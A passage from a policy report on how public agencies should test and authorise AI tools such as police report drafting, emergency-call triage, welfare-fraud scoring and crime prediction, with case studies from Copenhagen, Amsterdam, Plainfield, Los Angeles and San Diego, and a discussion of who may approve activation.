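With the slower check, the agency can examine only about a third of its summaries and still save time. With links to the source, it can check all of them and still save time, so leaving links out was a real drawback of the pilot. The Home Office left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. But a quick check of linked passages will miss most omissions, so it is less thorough than the slower check.

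The formula also leaves out the harm from uncaught errors. Suppose an agency produces 1,000 summaries, 9 per cent of them are faulty, and staff fully check a random 10 per cent. The checks take 120 hours and leave a net saving of about 263 hours. Staff find around nine faulty summaries, and about 81 remain in use. A random sample is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it does little to protect the people affected by the unchecked summaries.

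If the time saved before additional checking, *m*, is close to zero, as it apparently was in Manchester, any additional checking makes using the tool slower than writing without it. The agency would then need another reason to use it, such as helping officers who find writing difficult.

### Which checks suit which uses

The right check depends on what a mistake would cost and whether staff have time to look at the source before they act.

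| Use | Before activation | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a staff meeting | A short trial | People who attended correct the draft |
| Emergency calls | Test on old recordings with known weapons, injuries and addresses | Keep the call-taker's notes visible, and compare a weekly sample with the recordings |
| Care records | Test paired records that differ only in gender or another trait | Read the full notes before reducing anyone's care |
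| Asylum and benefit decisions | Specialists compare summaries with full records | Read the full record before every refusal |
| Police reports and witness statements | Test on past cases, using the video as well as the audio | Officers write notes first, then check the draft against the recording |

A reviewer checking for omissions has to list the important facts in the source record before opening the summary, then look for each one in the summary. A reviewer who reads the summary first will tend to check only the facts it contains.

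Officers can also check a draft against their own notes when nobody has time to replay the whole recording. In the RTI International podcast, Adams recommended that officers produce an outline, rough notes or a spoken account before the software drafts anything, and then edit every sentence of the draft. The notes may include something the software left out, and they can record what the officer saw, which a tool that uses only audio would miss. Officers who have written part of a report are also likely to remember the incident better if they have to testify a year later.

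An agency should also test whether the officers who review drafts catch mistakes. Axon says that Draft One can put deliberate errors in a draft for officers to correct. This shows whether officers are reading the text, but an officer could remove an absurd sentence and still miss a plausible false one. Deleting an important fact from an occasional test draft would be a harder and more useful exercise, provided the draft never enters a real case file.

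The invented city tests its call summaries on 300 old recordings in which the caller mentioned a weapon. Even if no summary left out the weapon, the test would show only that the true omission rate was probably below 1 per cent. The summaries actually leave it out in six calls, or 2 per cent. The city receives about 50 such calls a week, so officers who relied on the summary alone would arrive unprepared about once a week. The reviewers therefore recommend that call-takers record any weapon in a separate field that appears above the summary and that the software cannot change.

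## How prediction and dispatch tools perform and what checks they need

To test a prediction or dispatch tool, an agency has to compare the tool's outputs with what later happened and count how often they were right. The count is easy to misread, and a supplier's overall accuracy figure is often the least useful part of it.

### Scores and thresholds

Many prediction tools give each case a score, often between 0 and 1. The supplier or the agency picks a threshold, and the software flags every case that scores above it. A false positive is a case the software flags wrongly, such as an honest benefits applicant whom a city then investigates. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

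The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the score is a reliable probability, the agency should flag a case whenever the score is higher than

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the harm of a false positive and *M* is the harm of a missed case. Suppose that missing a cardiac arrest is 49 times as bad as sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent, and many of the alerts will be wrong even though the agency has chosen sensibly. If investigating an honest applicant is about as bad as missing a dishonest one, the threshold is 50 per cent.

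Nobody can measure these harms precisely. But an agency that keeps the supplier's default threshold accepts the supplier's view of how much worse one is than the other, usually without knowing what that view is.

### How an accurate tool can be mostly wrong

The base rate is the share of all cases that really are what the tool is looking for. When the base rate is low, a tool can be right about nearly every case and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags.

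Copenhagen's emergency medical service used machine-learning software that analysed emergency calls and could alert dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) covered 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. The software recognised 85.0 per cent of the arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert on 97.4 per cent of the other calls (its specificity). The table applies those rates to 100,000 calls.

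| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 558 | 2,583 | 3,141 |
| No alert | 99 | 96,760 | 96,859 |
| Total | 657 | 99,343 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 97.3 per cent of the calls correctly, but only 558 of its 3,141 alerts (17.8 per cent) are correct. Most alerts are false because the software wrongly flags a small percentage of the very large group of calls that need no alert. A program that never gave an alert would classify about 99.3 per cent of the calls correctly and would be worthless, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to a tool that looks for something rare.

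The share of correct alerts also depends on where an agency uses the tool. If the same software screened only a group of calls in which 10 per cent concerned cardiac arrests, about 78 per cent of its alerts would be correct. To estimate how many alerts will be wrong, an agency therefore needs the tool's sensitivity and specificity from the supplier, and its own base rate.

A tool that is usually wrong when it gives an alert may still be worth having. In Copenhagen, the service had already sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in their trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which many cities would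 consider acceptable.

The same proportion of mistakes would be much harder to defend if each alert started a fraud investigation. It would also be harder to defend for Seattle's nurse-line prompts, because a wrong prompt can delay care.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a tool called Smart Check to do the first screening of welfare applications. Under the existing process, a caseworker who finds an application suspicious can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

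The designers took considerable care. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores staff can trace to individual facts. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and described the pilot in the Dutch government's algorithm register, where it said that an enforcement employee would check the tool's results.

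The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The developers then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily and others less. The gap nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

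The live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, did not reproduce these results. Smart Check increased the number of people flagged and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, so the bias had changed direction. The city stopped the pilot that November. It estimated its spending at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a tool it had expected to save €2.4 million a year.

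The threshold, which the city had set at 0.56, was probably part of the problem. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three newsrooms, pointed out that more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. A model trained on that mixture will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, so a score of 0.56 did not mean a 56 per cent chance of a serious error. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

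Reviewers also had to decide what an unbiased result would look like. This table shows how the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants before the developers reweighted the data.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that appears worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
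| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city tried to equalise the figures in the second row so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. This was a reasonable choice, but a Dutch applicant could object that a flag against them was more likely to be wrong. When the true rate of errors differs between two groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. An agency should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results, or it may choose whichever one makes the tool look fair.

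The published accounts differ on how the pilot worked. The joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports' own account of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is correct, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record, and the 2023 applications may have differed from the earlier ones. Having the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications would have given a clearer comparison.

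When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that was also biased. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to this process was itself a decision. His objection is fair, but the city still had good reason to drop a tool that produced more investigations without choosing them any better. It would have been better to correct the caseworkers' bias at the same time.

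### Crime predictions in Plainfield

PredPol, the crime prediction software that Los Angeles police used until 2020, was renamed Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the city's police between February and December 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a square about 500 feet wide and a shift of just under 12 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if a reported crime matched all three.

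Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half of one per cent, were correct. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 out of 5,722 were correct, and for burglary, about one in a thousand.

These percentages were bound to be low, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with only 336 reports of the relevant crimes in ten months. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, only 1.4 per cent of the predictions would have been correct. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, which is a more informative figure. The Markup considered this figure less useful, since officers need to know where to go before a crime happens. But a city can compare it directly with the share that a cheaper method would have predicted.

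A map of last year's crimes is an obvious, cheaper alternative to prediction software. Crime is concentrated in a few places, and one study of Seattle found half of all reported incidents on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers there thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Even an accurate forecast has little value if it contains only what officers already know.

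Plainfield is a good place to test the forecasts because its police hardly used them. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 places the software originally predicted, and the department said that even those visits were coincidences, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). If officers patrol a predicted place and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the offender. Patrols can also make a forecast look better than it is, because officers record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. The journalists excluded the 129 visited predictions, so neither effect could have distorted the result much.

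The comparison still depends on crimes that people reported. A 2019 government survey found that only 41 per cent of violent crime victims in the United States went to the police. The results are also dated, because Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the code for predicting crime. Today's forecasts may be much better, but a city can test them in the same way by producing them for a while without showing them to anyone.

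The invented city tests its crime forecast for eight weeks. It divides the map into 400 squares, and each shift the software marks the 20 with the highest expected crime, or 5 per cent of the city. Of the 250 burglaries that residents report, 45 fall in a marked square. Twenty squares chosen at random would have contained about 12 or 13, so the software clearly does better than chance. But 43 of the burglaries fall in the 20 squares that had the most burglaries last year. The reviewers report both numbers because the forecast has shown no convincing advantage over a map that an analyst could draw in an hour.

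### Separating the parts of dispatch

Dispatch software may do any of three jobs. Call triage means deciding what is wrong and how urgent it is. Unit recommendation means proposing which crew or vehicle should go, and automatic sending means issuing the order without a dispatcher's confirmation. An agency should test each job separately, because software that reliably picks the nearest car can still produce the wrong response if it misclassifies a stabbing as a noise complaint.

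| Job | A serious mistake | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Call triage | Rating an urgent call as minor | Missed emergencies, false alerts, and dispatchers' decisions with and without the software |
| Unit recommendation | Proposing a car that is close on the map but slow to arrive | Travel times and suitable crews, compared with dispatchers' choices on old calls |
| Automatic sending | Sending a crew to the wrong address before anyone notices | Wrong orders, and how quickly dispatchers recall them |

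Software that answers calls also performs triage, even on a non-emergency line, because people sometimes ring the wrong number or do not realise how ill they are. Suppose that one call in 100 on such a line is really an emergency, and the software passes 95 per cent of those to a person. It would fail to pass on 50 emergencies in every 100,000 calls. An agency that measured only how many routine calls the software completed would count some of those 50 as successes.

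### The Copenhagen trial

Researchers in Copenhagen tested whether cardiac-arrest alerts changed what dispatchers did, which is a harder test than measuring the software alone. Between September 2018 and December 2019, they randomly assigned calls on which the software suspected an arrest either to show the alert prominently on the dispatcher's main screen or to record it without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

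After the researchers removed false alerts and calls that did not qualify, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

| Result | With alerts shown | Without alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised by the dispatcher | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Callers given CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only calls with an alert could enter the trial, so the software had correctly identified every arrest in the table. Dispatchers in the first group missed 22 arrests even though the screen showed a correct warning.

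Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They wished they had trained the dispatchers more, and they wanted the software to give fewer false alerts. It is understandable to ignore alerts when about four in five are wrong, particularly if a dispatcher cannot tell which are right. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool did not explain its predictions, so it did not help dispatchers tell the difference.

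The alerts also had little room to improve the results. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests across all calls, but 90.5 per cent of those that the software had identified without alerting them. The software was probably best at recognising arrests that were also fairly obvious to a person. On average, its alerts came only about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves.

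The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, because it was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points and the observed difference was 2.6. If that difference was real, the alerts led dispatchers to recognise one more cardiac arrest in about every 38, which would matter a great deal to the patient. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the alerts were useless. It is still good evidence that a city cannot assume callers will benefit just because the software is accurate.

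Software for understanding speech has improved greatly since 2018, and a current tool would probably produce fewer false alerts. Dispatchers might then take more notice of the alerts, but an agency would have to run its own comparison to find out. Michael Sayre, the Seattle fire department's medical director, co-wrote the trial paper, so Seattle had an unusually well-informed adviser when it introduced live prompts. The city could have started by showing the prompts on a random half of suitable calls and comparing what happened to callers in each half.

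The software also processed only about three-quarters of the calls during the trial, because the servers were too small and sometimes stopped working.

### The Los Angeles vote

On 8 December 2026, the Los Angeles City Council voted 13 to 1 against a ten-year contract with Axon worth nearly $259 million. The contract covered body cameras, Tasers, in-car video, evidence-management software and a pilot of AI-assisted call-taking and dispatch. Council members objected mainly to the pilot, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council Rejects 10-Year, $259M Contract With Axon Amid Labor Concerns* (2026).

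The concerns raised were about jobs and bargaining rather than accuracy. Two union representatives, both dispatchers, said that the city had about 130 vacancies for emergency dispatchers. Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez said that a programme that could take away dispatchers' jobs raised the question of whether the city first had to negotiate with their union. With that many vacancies, software could relieve overworked staff without replacing anyone, but it could also give the city a reason never to fill the posts.

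The police department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, replied that the software would help dispatchers with an excessive number of non-emergency calls, and that trained people would continue to answer every 911 call. That limit is important, but it depends on which number the caller dials, not on what has happened to them. The city would still need to know how reliably the software recognised emergencies reported on the non-emergency line.

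Only the Board of Police Commissioners could amend the contract, so the council could not refuse the pilot, a small part of it, without also rejecting the body cameras. Gialamas warned that the previous contract had expired on 31 July and that some of the equipment was past its serviceable life. The council's president, Marqueece Harris-Dawson, asked the commissioners to take out the AI provision and return the contract within a week. If the department had brought the pilot to the council separately, members could have debated it without putting the rest of the equipment at risk.

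### Ben Green's argument about human oversight

Gialamas's assurance relied on people remaining in charge, as many government policies on AI do. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green (2021) concluded that people are generally unable to do the job these policies assign them, because they follow bad advice and often make results worse when they overrule the software. He also concluded that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

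There is a fair amount of evidence that people rely too much on software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which seeing a score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they stayed close to the score.

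Reliance may also grow with use. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article by a social psychologist, describes research in which people given direct answers relied on them more over time. When the software later gave wrong answers, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers in the first week could therefore become too confident in them.

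One good reply to Green is that many of these experiments did not involve professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Several of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Among the nine, the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker where experts did realistic work.

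This reply narrows Green's argument without refuting it. The dispatchers in Copenhagen were nurses and paramedics handling real calls, and they made the opposite mistake by ignoring correct alerts. Green's objection applies to both errors, since a reviewer adds little by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Both may happen because checking takes effort that people cannot always spare.

Supporters of oversight can also argue that agencies should improve it rather than abandon it. How well it works depends on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so an agency can change it. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to the software, and making sure they can overrule it in practice. These suggestions are sensible, but they involve measuring reviewers as carefully as the software, which few policies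 require.

Green proposes moving the scrutiny from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Amsterdam and Los Angeles each did about half of what Green wants. Amsterdam tested Smart Check thoroughly and stopped it because of the results, but it told the city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to abandon the project a year earlier. Los Angeles held a real vote, but the discussion was mostly about employment. The two cases suggest that Green is right to want both evidence and approval, because elected members who vote without test results will decide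 on other grounds.

### Checks when nobody has time to review

Green's objection is especially serious in dispatch because dispatchers have so little time. According to the Ford School's (2025) summary, Green told the Financial Times that human overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. A welfare officer under pressure can put a difficult file aside until the next morning, but a dispatcher in the Copenhagen trial recognised a cardiac arrest less than two minutes into the call. Checking an alert properly would mean asking more questions, which would use up the time the alert was supposed to save.

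*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three human roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision works poorly when there is no time to think. An agency can partly replace this approval with limits tested in advance, a way to cancel an order, and a review of samples afterwards.

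An agency can limit dispatch software to situations in which it has tested how the software performs. It can replay old calls through the software, compare the software's orders with what dispatchers did, and exclude the types of call that the software handled badly. The agency can also let the software add help but never withhold it. If the software automatically sends an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest, the journey may be wasted, but someone may die if it automatically declines to send one. The limits should be settings in the software, because a busy dispatcher may not remember a rule in a manual.

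A cancel option lets the crew leave at once while a dispatcher checks the order. This is safer than a countdown before departure if delay is the greater danger. It is less useful if the harm happens in the first minute, for example when armed officers are already outside the wrong house. Recalling a drone does not undo the filming it has already done. Cancelling a wrong order also does not send the right crew, so the screen should offer a replacement at the same time.

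The option to cancel an automated order works only if someone notices that the order is wrong. An agency can test this by inserting wrong orders into a training exercise and timing how long dispatchers take to cancel them. It should repeat the exercise after six months of normal use, when staff have got used to the software being right.

Sampling afterwards shows whether the limits still work, but a small random sample misses most individual mistakes, as it does with summaries. The agency should also review every cancelled order and every complaint for this reason.

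The sample also has to include calls for which the software raised no alert. Copenhagen's tool missed about 167 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, and a review of alerts alone would not have found them. The researchers identified them by linking the calls to a national register of cardiac arrests. A police department has no such register, but it can compare the priority given to each call with what officers found when they arrived.

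In the invented city, reviewers replay 4,000 old calls through automatic dispatch. The software chooses the same unit as the dispatcher in 3,400 of them, and in most of the others two cars were about equally close. But in 60 calls it chooses a car on the wrong side of the river, and in 24 it sends only one officer to a report of a weapon. The reviewers propose limiting the software to cars on the same side of the river as the call and leaving every call involving a weapon to a dispatcher. Both errors disappear when they replay the same calls with these limits. But they wrote the limits to fit those calls, so they replay another 4,000, and the software twice sends a car to the wrong one of two streets with the same name.

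## Who may authorise a feature

The invented city has test results for its three features, and each now needs approval from an authorising official, the person or body with the power to permit activation. Choosing this official is awkward because those most accountable for the software's failures may never have seen it, while its experts usually bear little responsibility.

### From the administrator to the council

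| Approver | What they know best | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Settings, user accounts and recent updates | Whether the system runs as configured |
| Programme manager | How staff use the tool on an ordinary shift | The results of one service |
| Chief AI officer | How similar tools perform across the agency | Whether the agency follows its rules on AI |
| Agency head | The agency's budget and its other risks | Everything the agency does |
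| Central ministry | How other agencies handle similar tools | Consistent standards across government |
| Elected body | What residents will accept | What agencies may do in the public's name |

Approval by a more senior official is not always safer. A programme manager who works with officers every day can probably judge whether they will rely too heavily on a summary, but an administrator can't. An agency head with forty documents to sign may approve whatever the manager recommends, even though the manager is often the person who asked for the tool.

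### Permission and the ability to flip the switch

An agency needs permission before it uses an information system. In US federal agencies this permission is called an authorisation to operate, and it mainly covers security and privacy. The Office of Management and Budget treats permission for an AI use as a separate process that does not replace this authorisation. A security team could therefore approve a dispatch platform even if nobody has decided whether it should send cars by itself.

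Anyone with administrator rights, often including the supplier, has the technical ability to switch a feature on. That is how Flock could open Mountain View's plate data without the police department's approval. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) recommends that a department test whether the supplier has applied the agreed settings rather than the defaults, and compare the list of authorised users with its employment records.

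In the invented city, the platform's administrator could turn on automatic dispatch by ticking a box. The city asks the supplier to require a second login, from the auditor's office, before anyone can tick it.

### Risk acceptance in US agencies

For every high-impact use of AI, federal agencies need a signed risk acceptance, which is a statement by an accountable official that the remaining risk is tolerable. The Office of Management and Budget wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve. For software that screens benefit claims, that would probably be the head of the benefits programme rather than the head of IT.

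Letting the head of a programme authorise a feature makes approval faster and leaves the decision to someone who understands the work. But that person also has a strong interest in approving it. The head of a benefits programme may need to clear a backlog by the end of the year, and if the software wrongly rejects people, those people suffer most of the harm.

The independent review that the memorandum requires should correct for this, but the reviewer has no veto, so an official can read serious objections and sign anyway. The chief AI officer can intervene if the use breaks the rules, but a use can comply and still be a bad idea. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired at deputy secretary level, with members from offices such as privacy, civil rights and budget. The memorandum does not require this board to vote on individual uses.

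A sensible reading of "appropriate" is that the approver should be the lowest-ranking official responsible for both the people who benefit from the feature and the people it could hurt. For example, a call-centre manager benefits if summaries save call-takers time, but patrol officers are in danger if a summary leaves out a gun, so the approver should be someone who runs both services.

### Pilots

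Federal pilots, which are trials on real work, can be exempt from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and make sure the agency tracks the certificate centrally. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, let people who deal with the AI opt in and out.

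The exemption makes sense because an agency often can't find out how a tool performs in practice without trying it. But the Office of Management and Budget does not define "limited". Seattle set a minimum length for its paramedic note-taking pilot, which does not limit how long the pilot can run. A useful certificate would state an end date, a maximum number of cases and the results that would stop the pilot early.

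Opting out offers little protection in emergency work. A caller whose husband has collapsed will not stop to consider whether to take part in a software trial, and "where possible" lets the agency go ahead when opting out is not possible. The limit on scale then has to provide most of the protection.

### Waivers

A waiver is a written release from one or more safeguards for a specific use, with reasons given. Only the chief AI officer may grant one, and the officer may not delegate this power downwards. To grant a waiver, the officer must find that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

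A replacement for a failed flood-warning tool might meet the first condition if testing it fully would leave a valley without warnings during the rainy season. The second condition is looser, since an understaffed agency could describe almost any paperwork as an impediment. The chief AI officer must therefore recertify each waiver every year, reassess it if circumstances change significantly, and tell the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days of granting or revoking it.

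Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allows, or state that they have none. An agency that publishes nothing has therefore not shown that it has no waivers. A statement that there are none may mean that every high-impact use meets the requirements, but an agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact or by running it as a pilot. Readers of an agency's inventory should therefore look at waivers alongside the published decisions that listed uses are not high-impact. Pilots are harder to count, because the memorandum requires agencies to track pilot certificates but not to publish them.

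The chief AI officer has a conflict of interest, because the same memorandum makes the officer responsible for promoting AI. The officer may also have to refuse a waiver to someone more senior. Large agencies must appoint a senior executive, but in smaller ones the officer may hold only grade 14 on the general pay scale. Reporting to the White House budget office gives the officer some support in refusing.

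### Canada's approvers

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, the approver's rank depends on the impact level from Canada's questionnaire.

| Impact level | Approval to operate |
|---|---|
| I | None |
| II | None |
| III | Deputy head, the senior civil servant who runs the department |
| IV | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At the lower levels, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else the deputy head names, must still complete and publish the assessment and apply the safeguards. But no one has to give formal permission before a Level II system goes live, even though the software may make final decisions.

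Fixing the approver's rank prevents a sponsor from looking for a friendly approver, but it makes the score more important. In a Canadian department, the single safeguard point that moved the hypothetical crime forecast down to Level II would also have removed the need for the deputy head's approval.

Officials have proposed closing part of this gap. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have the responsible official approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it. The secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that this official also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the secretariat before the system goes live. Some of these proposals may have been adopted in the June 2025 amendments.

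### San Diego's ordinance

In San Diego, the elected council decides whether to authorise a feature. The city's law grew out of a dispute over cameras that came bundled with streetlights. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to study traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article on the website of PANA, a local group that campaigned against the city's cameras. Police began using the footage in 2018, and the system was switched off in 2020 after public protests.

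The San Diego City Council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022, giving departments one year to obtain approval for technology they already used. Wray (2023) reported in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* that more than 300 items needed review and none had completed the process. In July 2023, the council voted unanimously to extend the grace period to four years, moving the deadline to September 2026, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023).

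A tool with strong police support was approved much faster. Two weeks after that vote, the council approved new streetlight cameras and automated licence-plate readers, which the City of San Diego (2023) described as the first technologies to go through the process.

The council narrowed the law in early 2024 despite strong opposition from privacy advocates, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). The mayor's reason, according to San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), was to resolve "unintended administrative consequences". This was a real problem, as hundreds of items were waiting. OB Rag's *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST* (2024) objected that the council had cut many of the provisions meant to ensure transparency about police technology.

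The amended law excludes printers, payroll software and other systems that hardly anyone would want a hearing on. It also excludes computer-aided dispatch, 911 communications, and departments' records and case management systems. These exclusions depend on the type of system, not on how much harm a new function could do. If the invented city were San Diego, its call summaries and automatic dispatch would probably be exempt from review.

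The crime forecast would be harder to classify. The law's definition of surveillance technology expressly includes software that forecasts criminal activity. But it excludes software police use to analyse data from approved or exempt technology, and the forecast analyses incident reports from an exempt records system. The city attorney would have to decide which provision prevails.

### The process in 2026

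Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* describes how the police get a new tool approved. They first decide whether it counts as surveillance technology. If it does, they write a policy for its use and present it to residents of every council district where they plan to deploy it, usually at one central meeting broadcast to other sites. They then write an impact report, taking residents' comments into account.

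The Privacy Advisory Board, a group of volunteers, has 90 days to review both documents. Its advice does not bind the council, and staff may proceed without the advice if the board misses the deadline. The council's Public Safety Committee considers the tool before the full council votes. To approve it, the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

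The rules for older technology are weaker than they look because items can stay in use for years while they wait for review. Once the board has ranked the existing items by their potential effect on civil rights, staff must submit at least one a month. At that minimum rate, 300 items would take 25 years, although the exemptions have presumably shortened the list. The city must stop using an item if the council has not authorised it within four meetings of first considering it, so the deadline does not start while the item is waiting.

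The council used its power to withdraw approval on 16 November 2026. It voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the use of Flock's plate readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to rescind its authorisation of the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The separate votes let members decide on each of two tools on the same poles, which the Los Angeles council could not do with its Axon contract.

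### Should elected members decide?

Supporters of council approval argue that only elected members can consent on the public's behalf to surveillance or to software that directs the police. A police chief can judge whether plate readers help solve burglaries, but has no special authority to decide how much privacy residents should give up. If residents dislike the council's decision, they can vote the members out.

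Elections are an imprecise way to express a view on one piece of software, and some of the people most affected, such as immigrants without citizenship, cannot vote. The argument still has some force, because a public vote by elected officials gives these people a chance to be heard. In San Diego, a coalition that included immigrant rights groups spent years arguing against the cameras, and several council members changed their minds.

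Councils are also more independent than the departments that want the tools. They do not run the police, and faster investigations do not improve their performance figures. But San Diego's council depends on the police for most of its information, since the police write both the use policy and the impact report.

The events of 2026 suggest this dependence is a serious weakness. A majority of the council had voted to continue the Flock contract five months before it ended the programme. Then news broke that police had allegedly used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS report republished by PANA. Raul Campillo, a council member who had supported the readers, changed his position and demanded an audit. The council acted within days of learning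 about the alleged tracking from the press.

Delay, the usual objection to council approval, is a good reason not to send the council everything, but a weaker reason not to send it a few important features. None of San Diego's 300 items got through in the first year, and people could die during a long wait for a tool that detects cardiac arrests. But San Diego approved its plate readers within a year of passing the law. It could also have shortened the queue by exempting items likely to do little harm, while keeping risky dispatch features under review.

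Few council members can assess an error rate, as critics also point out, but they don't need to if someone independent has measured it and explained it in plain language. Councils approve bridges without checking the engineers' calculations. San Diego requires that no effective alternative exist. Whether one exists is partly a technical question, and members can't answer it if the only comparison comes from the department that wants the tool. The council should therefore require a test by someone outside that department before it votes.

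Council votes are most useful when the main dispute is about what the public should put up with, and least useful when it is about whether the software works. If a feature raises both questions, an official should settle the technical one first.

### Urgent activation

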